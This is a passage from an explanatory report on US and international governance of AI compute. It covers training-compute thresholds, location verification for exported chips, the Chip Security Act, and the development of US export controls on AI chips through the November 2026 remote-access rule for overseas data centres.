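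The sixfold figure is very uncertain. Estimates of k differ so much across the three model families that the yearly gain could be anywhere between 1 and 50 times. Thresholds would not weaken at all at the low end of that range, but would be nearly worthless within a year at the high end. The formula also assumes that efficiency improves equally fast for small and large training runs, which Ho and colleagues did not have the data to check. Still, Kaplan's account of Anthropic's own models makes the low end hard to believe.

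Governments can respond by lowering the threshold from time to time. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* similarly concludes that treaty inspectors who want to detect a given capability must either monitor more compute over time or monitor a very large amount from the start. This conflicts with the advice to leave small-scale computing alone, because a threshold that keeps falling to cover a dangerous capability will eventually apply to university laboratories and medium-sized companies.

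In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed another option, in which AI companies would adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, objects that this measure misses everything a model learns in the later stage, reinforcement learning, in which developers reward it for doing tasks well. A limit on loss would have stopped OpenAI's GPT-4.5 before o3, even though GPT-4.5 was the weaker model. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 (0.876 against 0.902) but scored only 137 on a general capability index, where o3 scored 149.

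Kaplan would add capability tests after training and outside auditors inside the companies. Such tests are a better guide to danger than a count of operations, but they come later. The delay is a reasonable argument for keeping a compute threshold as a first filter, as long as nobody assumes that a model below it is safe.

### Why compute still matters

Better algorithms help developers with many chips as well as those with few. In the formula above, they raise b, which adds the same amount to everyone's score. A developer with ten times as much training compute as a rival therefore stays 0.39 points ahead, however efficient both become. The leading models improved by about 0.55 points a year, so that lead equals about eight months of progress.

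The calculation assumes that both sides use the same algorithms. If the leader keeps its discoveries secret, it pulls further ahead, but in practice many of them become known to competitors. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares Chinese developers to cyclists riding in another rider's slipstream, because they can use efficiency gains that American companies have already proved without running all the failed experiments themselves. The article estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind and that the gap would be about twice as long if they could not do this.

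Developers also use their chips for more than final training runs. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers need it for experiments, generating training data and reinforcement learning. A discovery that cuts the cost of the final run may have taken thousands of trial runs.

Serving customers takes much more compute. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites an estimate that inference used 44 per cent of OpenAI's compute. The company had around 500,000 AI chips at the start of 2025, and a 10^27 FLOP training run would have occupied perhaps half of them for three months. Josh You of Epoch AI thought that would have been "pretty irresponsible". The article gives a chip shortage as one reason that OpenAI's next big model, GPT-5, used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5. A small training run can therefore be a sign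 that compute is scarce.

The case for controlling chips is therefore stronger than the case for a fixed FLOP threshold. A country with few chips will struggle to match a rival's research or to offer AI to hundreds of millions of people, but it will probably be able to reproduce any particular capability one to three years after the leaders. Withholding chips can limit a rival's general strength for a long time, but against a specific ability, such as designing a dangerous virus, it does little more than give others time to prepare defences.

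### Could a chip prove where it is?

A government can withhold chips only if the chips it exports stay where it allowed them to go. Once a chip has left the country, officials mostly depend on paperwork and occasional inspections to know where it is. In May 2025, members of Congress from both parties introduced the Chip Security Act, which would make the Commerce Department require a more reliable way to check.

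The most technical option is a "ping". A server in a known location sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key stored in its hardware and returns. The server times the exchange. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond and no signal can go faster, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. If the server is in Singapore, the chip cannot be in Beijing, which is about 4,500 kilometres away. A slow network can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but never closer. To cheat, a smuggler would have to extract the key and put it in a device near the server, so the method depends on how well the key is protected. It also does not show who is using the chip.

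The bill would allow inspections or declarations by companies instead of pings, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* relays the sponsors' description of the bill as a requirement for "location verification", which makes it sound stricter than it is. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 in March 2026, in a version that did not force companies to add tracking technology or a remote off switch, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화*. Some of the industry's existing security practices would count towards compliance, and the Commerce Secretary could waive some of the rules to protect American competitiveness.

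Rehman (2026), a blogger with no legal background, criticises the March text as too weak in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*. The text allows "periodic" inspections, but an operator who knows when the inspectors are coming can move hardware before they arrive. Rehman points out that nuclear inspectors rely on surprise for this reason. The text also gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement.

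The bill is close to becoming law. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the last congressional leader whose approval it needed agreed in the first week of December to attach it to the annual defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, but it has not yet voted on this one. The current version would require a way to track where exported chips are or to monitor inventories.

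The chip industry's main public objection has been that the technology is not ready. In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could of course track the chips, but they put nothing in writing, and Foster has an interest in showing that tracking is feasible. Nvidia's own products have since made the objection hard to sustain. In the week of the Senate hearing, the company announced that smaller cloud companies outside the United States would have to install its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track the location of chips for US government audits. It remains unclear whether tracking works against smugglers, who will try to remove the software or feed it false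 readings.

Security is a more serious objection. Any feature that lets an outsider send commands to a chip gives hackers another target, and Nvidia argued in August 2025 that back doors and off switches would make everyone's computers less safe. This is a strong argument against remote shutdown, because one stolen key might disable thousands of machines, including those in hospitals or banks. It is weaker against a ping, because a chip that can only report its location cannot be turned off that way.

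Some methods also intrude on privacy more than others. A ping reveals little more than a rough distance. Monitoring what chips compute would help enforce rules on training, but it might expose customers' data or a company's research plans. Sastry and colleagues therefore propose research into methods that would let a regulator check a few facts about a computation without seeing its contents.

Foreign buyers may not believe such assurances, even if the engineering is good. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged tracking and shutdown features in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied that the chip had them. European governments already worry about American control over their cloud services, and chips that send information to the US government would probably add to that worry. Some buyers would look for other suppliers, and if enough of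 them did, the United States would lose part of the market concentration that makes controls on chips possible.

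## How does the United States decide who may buy AI chips?

A German or Japanese cloud company can buy as many AI chips as Nvidia will sell it, but a company in China or Saudi Arabia needs a US export licence to buy the most powerful ones. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes the rules and issues the licences.

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives BIS this power and exempts it from the public consultation that most federal regulations require. BIS can therefore tighten or loosen a control on the day it publishes the change, and since 2022 it has done both several times. The rules up to January 2025 mostly closed gaps in earlier ones. Since then the Trump administration has also allowed some sales in return for money or concessions in trade talks, or with conditions on the buyer.

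### How an export control works

Whether a sale needs a licence depends first on the product. BIS keeps the Commerce Control List, which defines controlled goods by their technical features. Entry 3A090 covers advanced AI chips, and entry 4A090 covers computers containing them.

BIS next considers where the chips are going. It sorts countries into groups, including D:5 for countries under a US arms embargo, D:4 for those that raise concerns about missile technology, and A:5 for close partners. Until November 2026, exporters needed a licence to send advanced AI chips to about 40 countries, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). They also needed one to supply any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in a restricted country, wherever the chips were going. A Malaysian company could therefore buy chips for a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, but Alibaba could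 not.

BIS also keeps an Entity List of companies, universities and other organisations that it considers a security risk. Sellers usually need a licence to supply them, even with ordinary American goods that anyone else in the same country could buy freely. Separate rules cover certain uses, such as weapons development.

Finally, each licence requirement has a review policy that tells officials how to treat applications. Under a presumption of approval, they approve an application unless they find a problem. Under case-by-case review, they decide each application with no presumption either way. A presumption of denial is close to a ban. BIS can open or close a market by changing the review policy alone, as it did for the H200 in January 2026.

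Export controls limited to American-made goods would miss most advanced AI chips, which are made in Taiwan. The foreign direct product rule therefore extends US export law to goods made abroad with certain American software, technology or equipment. Every leading foundry uses American tools, so the rule covers practically all advanced AI chips. In May 2025 BIS applied this reasoning to Chinese chips, warning that using Huawei's Ascend processors anywhere "risks violating" US rules, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*.

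### How the rules tightened from 2022 to 2024

BIS published its first controls on AI chips on 7 October 2022. They were meant to slow China's military modernisation, and they covered advanced chips, computers containing them and equipment for making them. A chip needed a licence for China if it scored at least 4,800 on a scale much like TPP and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia's A100, then its standard AI chip, performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second:

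312 × 16 = 4,992

The links on Nvidia's A100 ran at exactly 600 gigabytes a second, so Nvidia needed a licence to sell the chip in China. It slowed the links to 400, renamed the chip the A800 and kept selling it there. It later did much the same with the H100, whose Chinese version was the H800.

A year later BIS dropped link speed from the test, as Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* explains. With only a TPP limit, however, a buyer could have ordered a larger number of small chips, each below the limit but just as powerful together. BIS therefore added performance density, which is a chip's TPP divided by its area in square millimetres. The H100 has a TPP of 15,824 and an area of 814 square millimetres, so its density is about 19.4. Under the October 2023 rule, a data-centre chip came under control if it met any line of this table:

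| Category | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| Most restricted | 4,800 or more | Any |
| Most restricted | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| Less restricted | 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 |
| Less restricted | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to 5.92 |

Nvidia then designed another chip for China, the H20, which has a TPP of 2,368 and a density of 2.9. Its TPP is 32 below the threshold in the table's third line, and its density is 0.3 below the threshold in the fourth. The table has no column for memory, and the H20's memory was faster than the H100's, which made it a good chip for inference despite its slow arithmetic.

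The 2023 rule also dealt with buyers who obtained chips through third countries. BIS extended the licence requirement to 43 countries and added 13 organisations to the Entity List.

By late 2024 BIS had become more concerned about the chips China could make for itself. Its December 2024 rule, *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing*, extended US law to more foreign-made goods. Together with a companion rule, it restricted 24 more types of chipmaking equipment, added 140 organisations to the Entity List and controlled high-bandwidth memory for the first time. Two of the three main memory makers are South Korean, so the memory control relies heavily on the foreign direct product rule. Japan and the Netherlands, which have their own controls on chipmaking machines, were exempt from part of the package.

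The controls also had a gap at the foundries. TSMC had made processors for a customer that appeared to have no connection with Huawei, and the same design was then found in Huawei's products. In January 2025 BIS told foundries to presume that an advanced chip is a restricted AI chip unless they have good evidence that it isn't, such as the order coming from a designer that BIS trusts.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

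In its last full week, the Biden administration published a much broader rule, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, or AI Diffusion Rule. It required a licence for advanced AI chips worldwide, with exceptions that depended on a country's tier. The rule was meant to stop China from getting computing power through third countries, and to keep most of the world's largest AI data centres in the United States and allied countries.

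| Tier | Countries | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 close partners, including the UK, Germany, Japan and Taiwan | Almost unrestricted access |
| 2 | Most of the world | A national quota, plus extra capacity for approved data-centre companies |
| 3 | Restricted countries | Presumption of denial |

The basic quota for a Tier 2 country was 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027. That is equivalent to just under 50,000 H100s, at 15,824 TPP each, or half the number of chips a single large AI data centre may now contain. Small orders, up to about 1,700 H100s a year for each buyer, did not count towards the quota. An approved American cloud company could exceed the quota, but could not put more than 7 per cent of its AI computing power in any one Tier 2 country. The rule also restricted exports of the weights of unpublished models trained with 10^26 or more operations.

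Ten EU member states were in Tier 1 and the other 17, including Poland, were in Tier 2. The European Commission objected that this split the single market, and Nvidia argued that quotas would push buyers towards Chinese suppliers. Nvidia's argument is reasonable for countries that wanted only ordinary commercial capacity, although Huawei could hardly have supplied many of them in early 2025.

Two days before the compliance deadline of 15 May 2025, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. It formally rescinded the rule only in November 2026, as part of its remote-access rule, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports. Until then, the regulations still required a licence for exports worldwide, but according to official guidance, BIS was enforcing the requirement only for certain countries and for companies from restricted countries.

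### The H20 and the 15 per cent payment

In April 2025 the government told Nvidia by letter that it now needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. The letter also covered any chip that matched the H20's memory or link speeds, but the government did not change the published thresholds. Nvidia warned investors to expect a charge of up to $5.5 billion and recorded $4.5 billion for that quarter. China had previously provided at least a fifth of the company's data-centre revenue, according to RTTNews' *Nvidia Resumes H200 Chip Production For China After Receiving Purchase Orders* (2026).

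The administration reversed course in July. In August Trump confirmed that Nvidia and its American competitor AMD would get licences for their China-market chips and pay the government 15 per cent of the revenue. No published regulation provided for this payment, and its legality was doubtful because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the 2018 Act forbids BIS to charge a fee for considering a licence application.

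The payment raised little money because the Chinese government, already suspicious of tracking features in the H20, discouraged companies from buying it. The government later barred state-funded data centres from using foreign AI chips.

### The January 2026 rule

In December 2025, after meeting Xi Jinping, Trump said Nvidia could sell approved Chinese customers the H200, which has 6.7 times the total processing performance (TPP) of the H20. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the policy into law on 15 January, moving such chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review.

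The rule covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. AMD's MI325X falls just within both limits, at about 20,900 TPP and 6,000 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's H200 is also within them, with the same TPP as the H100 and a bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's newer B200, at around 36,000 TPP, is well above the TPP limit. A chip must also have been on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule, so a company cannot design a new chip to qualify.

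An applicant has to meet several conditions:

- Exports must not delay any American customer's order or take up foundry capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for American customers.
- Exports of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the company has shipped for use in the United States.
- An independent American laboratory must test every shipment in the United States, though it may test a sample of the chips.
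- The buyer must not be a military user, and must describe how it screens its own customers and secures the building.
- The applicant must list any intended remote users from China, Russia and six other places.

The 50 per cent cap allows more exports than it may seem to, because BIS counts all US sales since the product launched. A company that has sold a million units of a chip at home may send 500,000 to China, even if American demand has since moved on to newer chips. The laboratory checks only that a chip performs as described and is no more powerful than the licence allows. Use after delivery is much harder to verify, because exporters depend on what buyers tell them about the buyers' own customers and security. BIS says it will routinely confirm relevant parts of these certifications, but the rule leaves the method entirely to BIS.

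The easier policy applies only to exports from the United States to users inside China or Macau. Chips shipped directly from Taiwan still face a presumption of denial, and so do chips for a Chinese company's data centres outside China and Macau. Alibaba might therefore get a licence for H200s in Hangzhou but would probably be refused the same chips in Malaysia.

### How a tariff takes a share of export sales

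The requirement to ship from the United States also lets the government collect money. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so the most direct route to a Chinese customer would bypass the United States. Under the January arrangement, Nvidia imports the chips into the United States and pays a 25 per cent tariff under Section 232, the law on imports that threaten national security. The laboratory tests them, and Nvidia then exports them to China.

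The government collects the 25 per cent charge when the chips enter the United States, so it is formally an import tax, which the Constitution allows. The charge therefore has a firmer legal basis than the 15 per cent payment on the H20, although the economic effect is much the same. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. If the tariff applied to the full sale price of all those chips, the government received about $600 million.

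Chinese officials reportedly worried that the chips might pick up hidden vulnerabilities during their detour through the United States, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*.

### What Washington licensed and what China let in

For most of 2026, approvals far outnumbered deliveries. By May about ten Chinese companies had permission to buy H200s, but none had received any. On 14 July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress there had been "minimal exports" so far (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). The first sizeable deliveries to the mainland followed that summer, when ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 chips.

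The House Foreign Affairs Committee published the licensing figures on 19 November. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (2026) lists some of the entries, including 75,000 Nvidia chips for Tencent and a similar number of AMD chips for one of its subsidiaries. The committee's records listed these orders as "not shipped".

| Stage | Number of chips | Period | Source |
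|---|---|---|---|
| Companies asked to export | 3.4 million | December 2025 to May 2026 | Hindustan Times |
| BIS approved | 879,868 | December 2025 to May 2026 | Hindustan Times |
| In storage in Hong Kong | About 600,000 (H200s only) | November 2026 | CNA |
| Reached the mainland | About 10,000 each for several large internet companies | Mid to late 2026 | CNA |

The estimate of 600,000 stockpiled chips comes from two unnamed people quoted in CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, and it is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. The article implies that an eight-chip H200 server cost roughly $300,000 in autumn 2025. At that price, Nvidia's $2.4 billion would buy about 64,000 chips, and 600,000 would cost over $22 billion. Nvidia may not have recorded most of the stockpile as sales yet, or the estimate may be too high.

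US export law treats Hong Kong as part of China, so BIS counts chips there as already delivered. Beijing does not, and requires separate permission to bring them to the mainland. Its planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, approves each purchase individually, and Tom's Hardware's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* compares this to the Commerce Department's own licensing.

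Chinese officials reportedly told companies in July that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training, probably fewer than 200,000 in total, and should prefer Chinese chips for inference. This protects domestic chipmakers' sales where their chips are good enough. Chinese companies have also looked for American chips that need no licence. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker product that complies with the export rules, at a combined list price of over $35 billion.

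On 17 November, Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company had stopped shipping licensed H200-generation chips to China and had left them out of its sales forecast. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) notes that Nvidia gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent.

### The dispute over the H200 licences

Kessler argued that the sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Huang had argued that keeping American companies out of China could help their Chinese competitors. Both arguments depend on Chinese companies being able to buy American chips in large numbers, and Beijing has largely prevented that. Its import limits have also reduced the security risk that worries opponents, but the American safeguards deserve little credit for this, since BIS had approved far more chips than China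 let in.

The choice of buyers drew the sharpest criticism. Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD, which together got approval for about 272,000 chips, are all on a Pentagon list of alleged Chinese military companies. Being on the list does not itself bar a company from getting an export licence, because BIS uses its own definition of a military user. Chris McGuire, a former US official quoted in Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026), questioned whether the Commerce Department had carried out any serious security review. The department replied that the January rule had added significant national security requirements.

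Two later reports make that defence less convincing. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said Kessler had pressed staff to approve sales faster. According to a committee summary of testimony by Nvidia's top lawyer, the department sent Nvidia its proposed sale conditions, Nvidia asked Alibaba and ByteDance for comments, and the lawyer passed their views on to US agencies. Regulators often consult industry, but these conditions were safeguards against the buyers whose comments Nvidia sought. The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback* (2026) adds that it was unclear whether the department adopted any of their changes.

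Congress has considered removing some of the administration's discretion. In January 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42–2 for a bill that would make the Commerce Department require licences for certain AI chips (Roll Call, 2026). The administration has kept its policy of allowing sales of older chips. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that those chips needed no further restrictions.

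### Allies, the Gulf and the AI export programme

After BIS dropped the Diffusion Rule, close allies could again buy chips without a licence or a quota. The Gulf states still needed licences, and they wanted far more chips than most countries did. In May 2025 Trump visited the region and agreed to cooperate on AI with the United Arab Emirates, which plans one of the world's largest data-centre sites. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised the Emirati company G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain to each buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips, subject to security and reporting requirements.

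The UAE has since gained a much better position. On 10 July 2026 BIS moved it into Country Group A:5 with the rule Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), citing its military cooperation, its investments in the United States and its own export controls. For AI chips, however, the country as a whole did not get an ally's treatment. Only approved buyers can get them without a licence:

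- Emirati government agencies, but not state-owned companies or contractors;
- G42 and its cloud company Core42;
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries.

The approval for G42 and Core42 expires on 6 April 2027. They must become US companies by then or apply again, so the United States is using access to chips to influence who owns a foreign AI company. Other companies can ask to join the list. The Commerce Secretary decides within 30 days, after consulting the Secretary of State and the national security adviser. The rule gives no role to the Defense Department, which normally takes part in licence reviews.

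By the summer of 2026, the answer for an H200 therefore varied a good deal from buyer to buyer:

| Buyer | Licence needed? | Review policy |
|---|---|---|
| German cloud company | No | |
| Malaysian cloud company | No, until November 2026 | |
| G42 in the UAE | No, since July 2026 | |
| Saudi company | Yes | Individual application |
| Alibaba, for use in China | Yes | Case by case if the chips ship from the US, otherwise presumed denial |
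| Alibaba, for use in Malaysia | Yes | Presumed denial |

The November remote-access rule added Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil to the countries that need licences, with an exception for certain American companies.

The American AI Exports Program promotes sales of American AI abroad. In an executive order of 23 July 2025, Trump told the Commerce Department to invite groups of companies to propose "full-stack" packages, which combine chips and servers with data systems, models, security measures and applications. The government can support the packages it selects with diplomacy, loans and guarantees. Participants must still comply with export controls, so a Saudi buyer, for instance, would need a chip licence as well as a place in the programme.

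### The suspended Affiliates Rule

The Entity List long applied only to the organisations it named, so a listed company could often keep buying through a subsidiary with a different name. On 30 September 2025 BIS published the Affiliates Rule, which automatically extends the restrictions to any company in which one or more listed organisations together own at least 50 per cent, directly or indirectly. For example, a business comes under the rule if one listed company owns 30 per cent of it and another owns 20 per cent.

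This would make less difference for advanced AI chips than for other goods, because any company with a Chinese parent already needs a licence to buy them. It would matter more for the many less advanced products that an unlisted subsidiary can buy freely, and for subsidiaries outside China.

The rule was in force for only about six weeks. BIS suspended it from 10 November 2025 as part of a trade truce in which China suspended its own restrictions on exports of rare earths, metals that many industries need. The suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026, but BIS extended it to 10 January 2027, the truce's new end date. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) notes that BIS gave no substantive reason for the extension. Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026) explains that the rule returns automatically when the suspension ends unless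 BIS acts again.

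## Can a government control chips that are rented from abroad?

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not buy an advanced AI chip could usually rent the same chip in another country. iFlytek, a Chinese speech-recognition company, was an early example. CSIS's *Addressing Gaps in U.S. Export Controls* cites a Financial Times report that iFlytek could no longer buy Nvidia's A100s after the October 2022 controls but could still use them through cloud providers.

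BIS advised that supplying computing capacity was not an export, because its rules cover goods, software and technology that someone ships or hands over. A cloud customer receives only the results of a calculation, while the chip stays where it is. BIS held that view for nearly twenty years, according to Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*. In October 2023 it began requiring a licence for chips exported "for an entity" headquartered in China, wherever the chips were going, but it did not say whether "for" included chips that the entity only rented.

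The rental business grew quickly. As China's direct imports fell, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* (January 2025), the analyst Dylan Patel described ByteDance as a top customer of Oracle's and Google's clouds. He put Malaysia's new data-centre capacity at around three gigawatts in a few years, much of it for Chinese companies.

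In May 2025 BIS warned suppliers about cloud companies that train models for Chinese firms. According to Mondaq, it called such training a red flag for weapons or military-intelligence use, but the warning did not restrict ordinary commercial rentals.

### What the November 2026 rule requires

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November as an interim final rule, which means that it applies while BIS collects comments. Anyone exporting advanced AI chips, or servers containing them, now needs a licence if they know that the chips are going to a certain kind of data centre. This is a data centre outside the United States that gives companies from restricted countries access to more than 12 million "aggregate TPP", or will do so. Aggregate TPP is the sum of the TPP of all the chips involved. At its 8-bit speed the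 H100 has a TPP of 1,979 × 8 = 15,832, so the limit works out as:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758, or roughly 760 chips.

Fewer chips are needed to exceed the limit with newer hardware. According to National Law Review, 334 of Nvidia's B200s are enough, as are four of its largest current racks. A cluster of 760 H100s draws only about one megawatt, excluding cooling. In a year at 40 per cent of top speed, it would complete about 9.5 × 10^24 operations, just under the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

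The limit applies to what restricted companies can use, regardless of the data centre's size. A data centre with 50,000 H100s could rent 500 of them to Alibaba without a licence. It is less clear whether it would need one to rent another 500 to Tencent. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) seems to read the limit as a total for all restricted companies, while Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) advises operators to keep a separate count for each customer group.

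Several provisions deal with obvious ways around the limit:

- Separate data centres count as one if they share computing resources or workloads "as a unified whole", even if the only link between them is digital.
- As under earlier rules, subsidiaries of restricted companies count as restricted.
- Indirect access counts too. A customer from an unrestricted country can trigger the rule by training a model for a Chinese company or supplying one to it.

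A Chinese company could still rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected operators. This would not help much with training one large model, because the chips have to exchange results constantly and connecting the sites would make them "linked". It would work better for inference, since each site can run its own copy of a model. The rule therefore probably restricts training more than inference, although BIS wants to limit both.

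Chip sellers that supply a data centre have to find out who its customers are. They must obtain the data centre's records of screening those customers, including whether people or companies in restricted countries directly or indirectly own or control any of them. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knew of a prohibited use unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping.

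The duty continues after delivery. If a data centre later starts renting more than the limit to a restricted company, whoever owns or operates the chips needs a licence, even if someone else imported them. Data centres that already had such customers when BIS published the rule have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to keep renting to them.

BIS exempts computing used only for commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose videos for a social media feed or products for an online shopper. The supplier must report the arrangement, and the system may not generate new text, images or other content. A cluster that is also used to train a chatbot does not qualify. Katten also points out that the rule's introduction contradicts the exemption by requiring operators that serve recommender systems to have a licence after 90 days. Katten recommends confirming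 that the exemption is available before relying on it.

### A Malaysian data centre with a Chinese-owned tenant

A hypothetical Malaysian-owned data centre in Johor has 4,000 H100s. Since 2025 it has rented 1,000 of them to a company in Singapore whose parent is in Hangzhou. The tenant is a restricted company because of its parent, and the 1,000 chips it rents total 15.8 million TPP. The table shows how the result changes if these facts change.

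| Arrangement | Aggregate TPP | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The tenant keeps its 1,000 chips | 15.8 million | The operator needs a licence by 17 February 2027 |
| The tenant cuts back to 700 chips | 11.1 million | No licence needed for the rental |
| The tenant cuts back to 700 but uses 200 more at a linked site in Thailand | 14.2 million | Licence needed |
| The tenant uses its 1,000 chips only to recommend videos | 15.8 million | Probably exempt, once the supplier reports it |
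| The tenant leaves, and a Malaysian start-up rents the 1,000 chips to train a model for the Hangzhou parent | 15.8 million | Licence needed before the new use begins |

The operator must also consider the 2023 rule on exports "for an entity". BIS now says this rule always covered chips in a data centre where a restricted company was the main remote user, with more than half of the computing power. The Hangzhou company's subsidiary uses a quarter, so on that reading the rule does not cover this operator's chips. If the data centre had held only 1,500 chips, the same tenant would have used two-thirds of them, and on BIS's reading the original sale of the chips may already have been illegal. BIS encourages companies in that position to report themselves.

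Suppose the operator wants to buy 500 B200s for a Malaysian bank. It needs a licence whoever its tenants are, because Malaysia is one of five countries for which the new rule requires one. Even without that requirement, the worldwide limit could apply because of the Chinese-owned tenant. The limit depends on what the whole data centre provides to restricted companies, so read literally, it also covers new chips for the bank.

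### Licences for five countries and the UAE

The five countries are Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. BIS considers the risk of smuggling from them unacceptably high. It will decide applications case by case, taking into account how well each country enforces its own export controls. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries. BIS also threatens import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status under US export rules for governments that tolerate evasion.

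Companies with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent can receive chips in the five countries without a licence, as long as the exporter reports the transactions to BIS every month. This gives American cloud companies an advantage over local ones, but it does not exempt them from the worldwide limit. For example, an American-owned data centre in Johor can import H100s without a licence but needs permission to rent 1,000 of them to Alibaba.

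Chips going to the UAE need a licence unless every party to the transaction is on the approved list that BIS created in July, as Holland & Knight explain. An American cloud company that is not on the list can therefore supply its own data centre in Malaysia without a licence but needs a licence to supply one in Abu Dhabi.

### Foundries, chip designers and the end of the AI Diffusion Rule

A Chinese company could also get advanced chips by designing its own and paying a foreign foundry to make them. The new rule removes two ways for foundries to overcome the January 2025 presumption that an advanced chip is a restricted AI chip. This change applies when the designer or its ultimate parent is in one of the five countries or a country for which licences were already needed. Such designers now generally need one of two trusted statuses, "approved" or "authorized", according to National Law Review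 (2026). If a designer has neither, the foundry needs a licence to send certain advanced chips anywhere.

This affects some friendly countries. Holland & Knight warns that Israeli chip designers cannot qualify as "authorized" and that those not already "approved" face immediate disruption.

Rescinding the AI Diffusion Rule removes the country tiers, the worldwide licence requirement and the control on exporting the weights of unpublished models. The foreign direct product rule for advanced chips remains, so US law still covers AI chips from Taiwan.

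### Does BIS have the authority?

BIS calls the new limit a "logical extension of existing controls". The argument is strongest for chip sales, because BIS has long restricted exports based on how the buyer will use the goods, and asking who will rent the chip is not very different.

The legal case for control is weaker once the chip is in Johor and only the customer renting it changes. BIS treats this as a transfer within a foreign country, which its regulations define as a change of end use or end user. But BIS spent years advising companies that selling computing capacity was outside its rules, and the law firm WilmerHale doubts that the 2018 Act clearly authorises every part of the new rule.

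The 90-day deadline appears to have the weakest legal basis. If the same tenant keeps using the same chips, nobody has exported anything and the use has not changed. WilmerHale notes that the rule does not identify which prohibition the licence would lift. BIS does threaten to restrict future exports to data centres that continue without a licence, and that may be enough to make them comply, since most will want newer chips.

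National Law Review also criticises BIS's claim about the 2023 rule, mocking the idea that a ban had existed for three years without the industry noticing. A company that relied on BIS's published advice would have a sympathetic case, but bringing it to court would be difficult. The 2018 Act exempts BIS from the usual procedure for challenging a regulation, so the company would probably have to argue that BIS had exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution.

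The rule's origin is also unusual. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) attributes the text to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS," a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. WilmerHale sees this as a sign that agencies disagreed about whether to issue the rule. The rule's origin does not make it invalid, but a challenger could use that origin to question whether BIS believes its own legal argument.

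### The Remote Access Security Act and data centres in America

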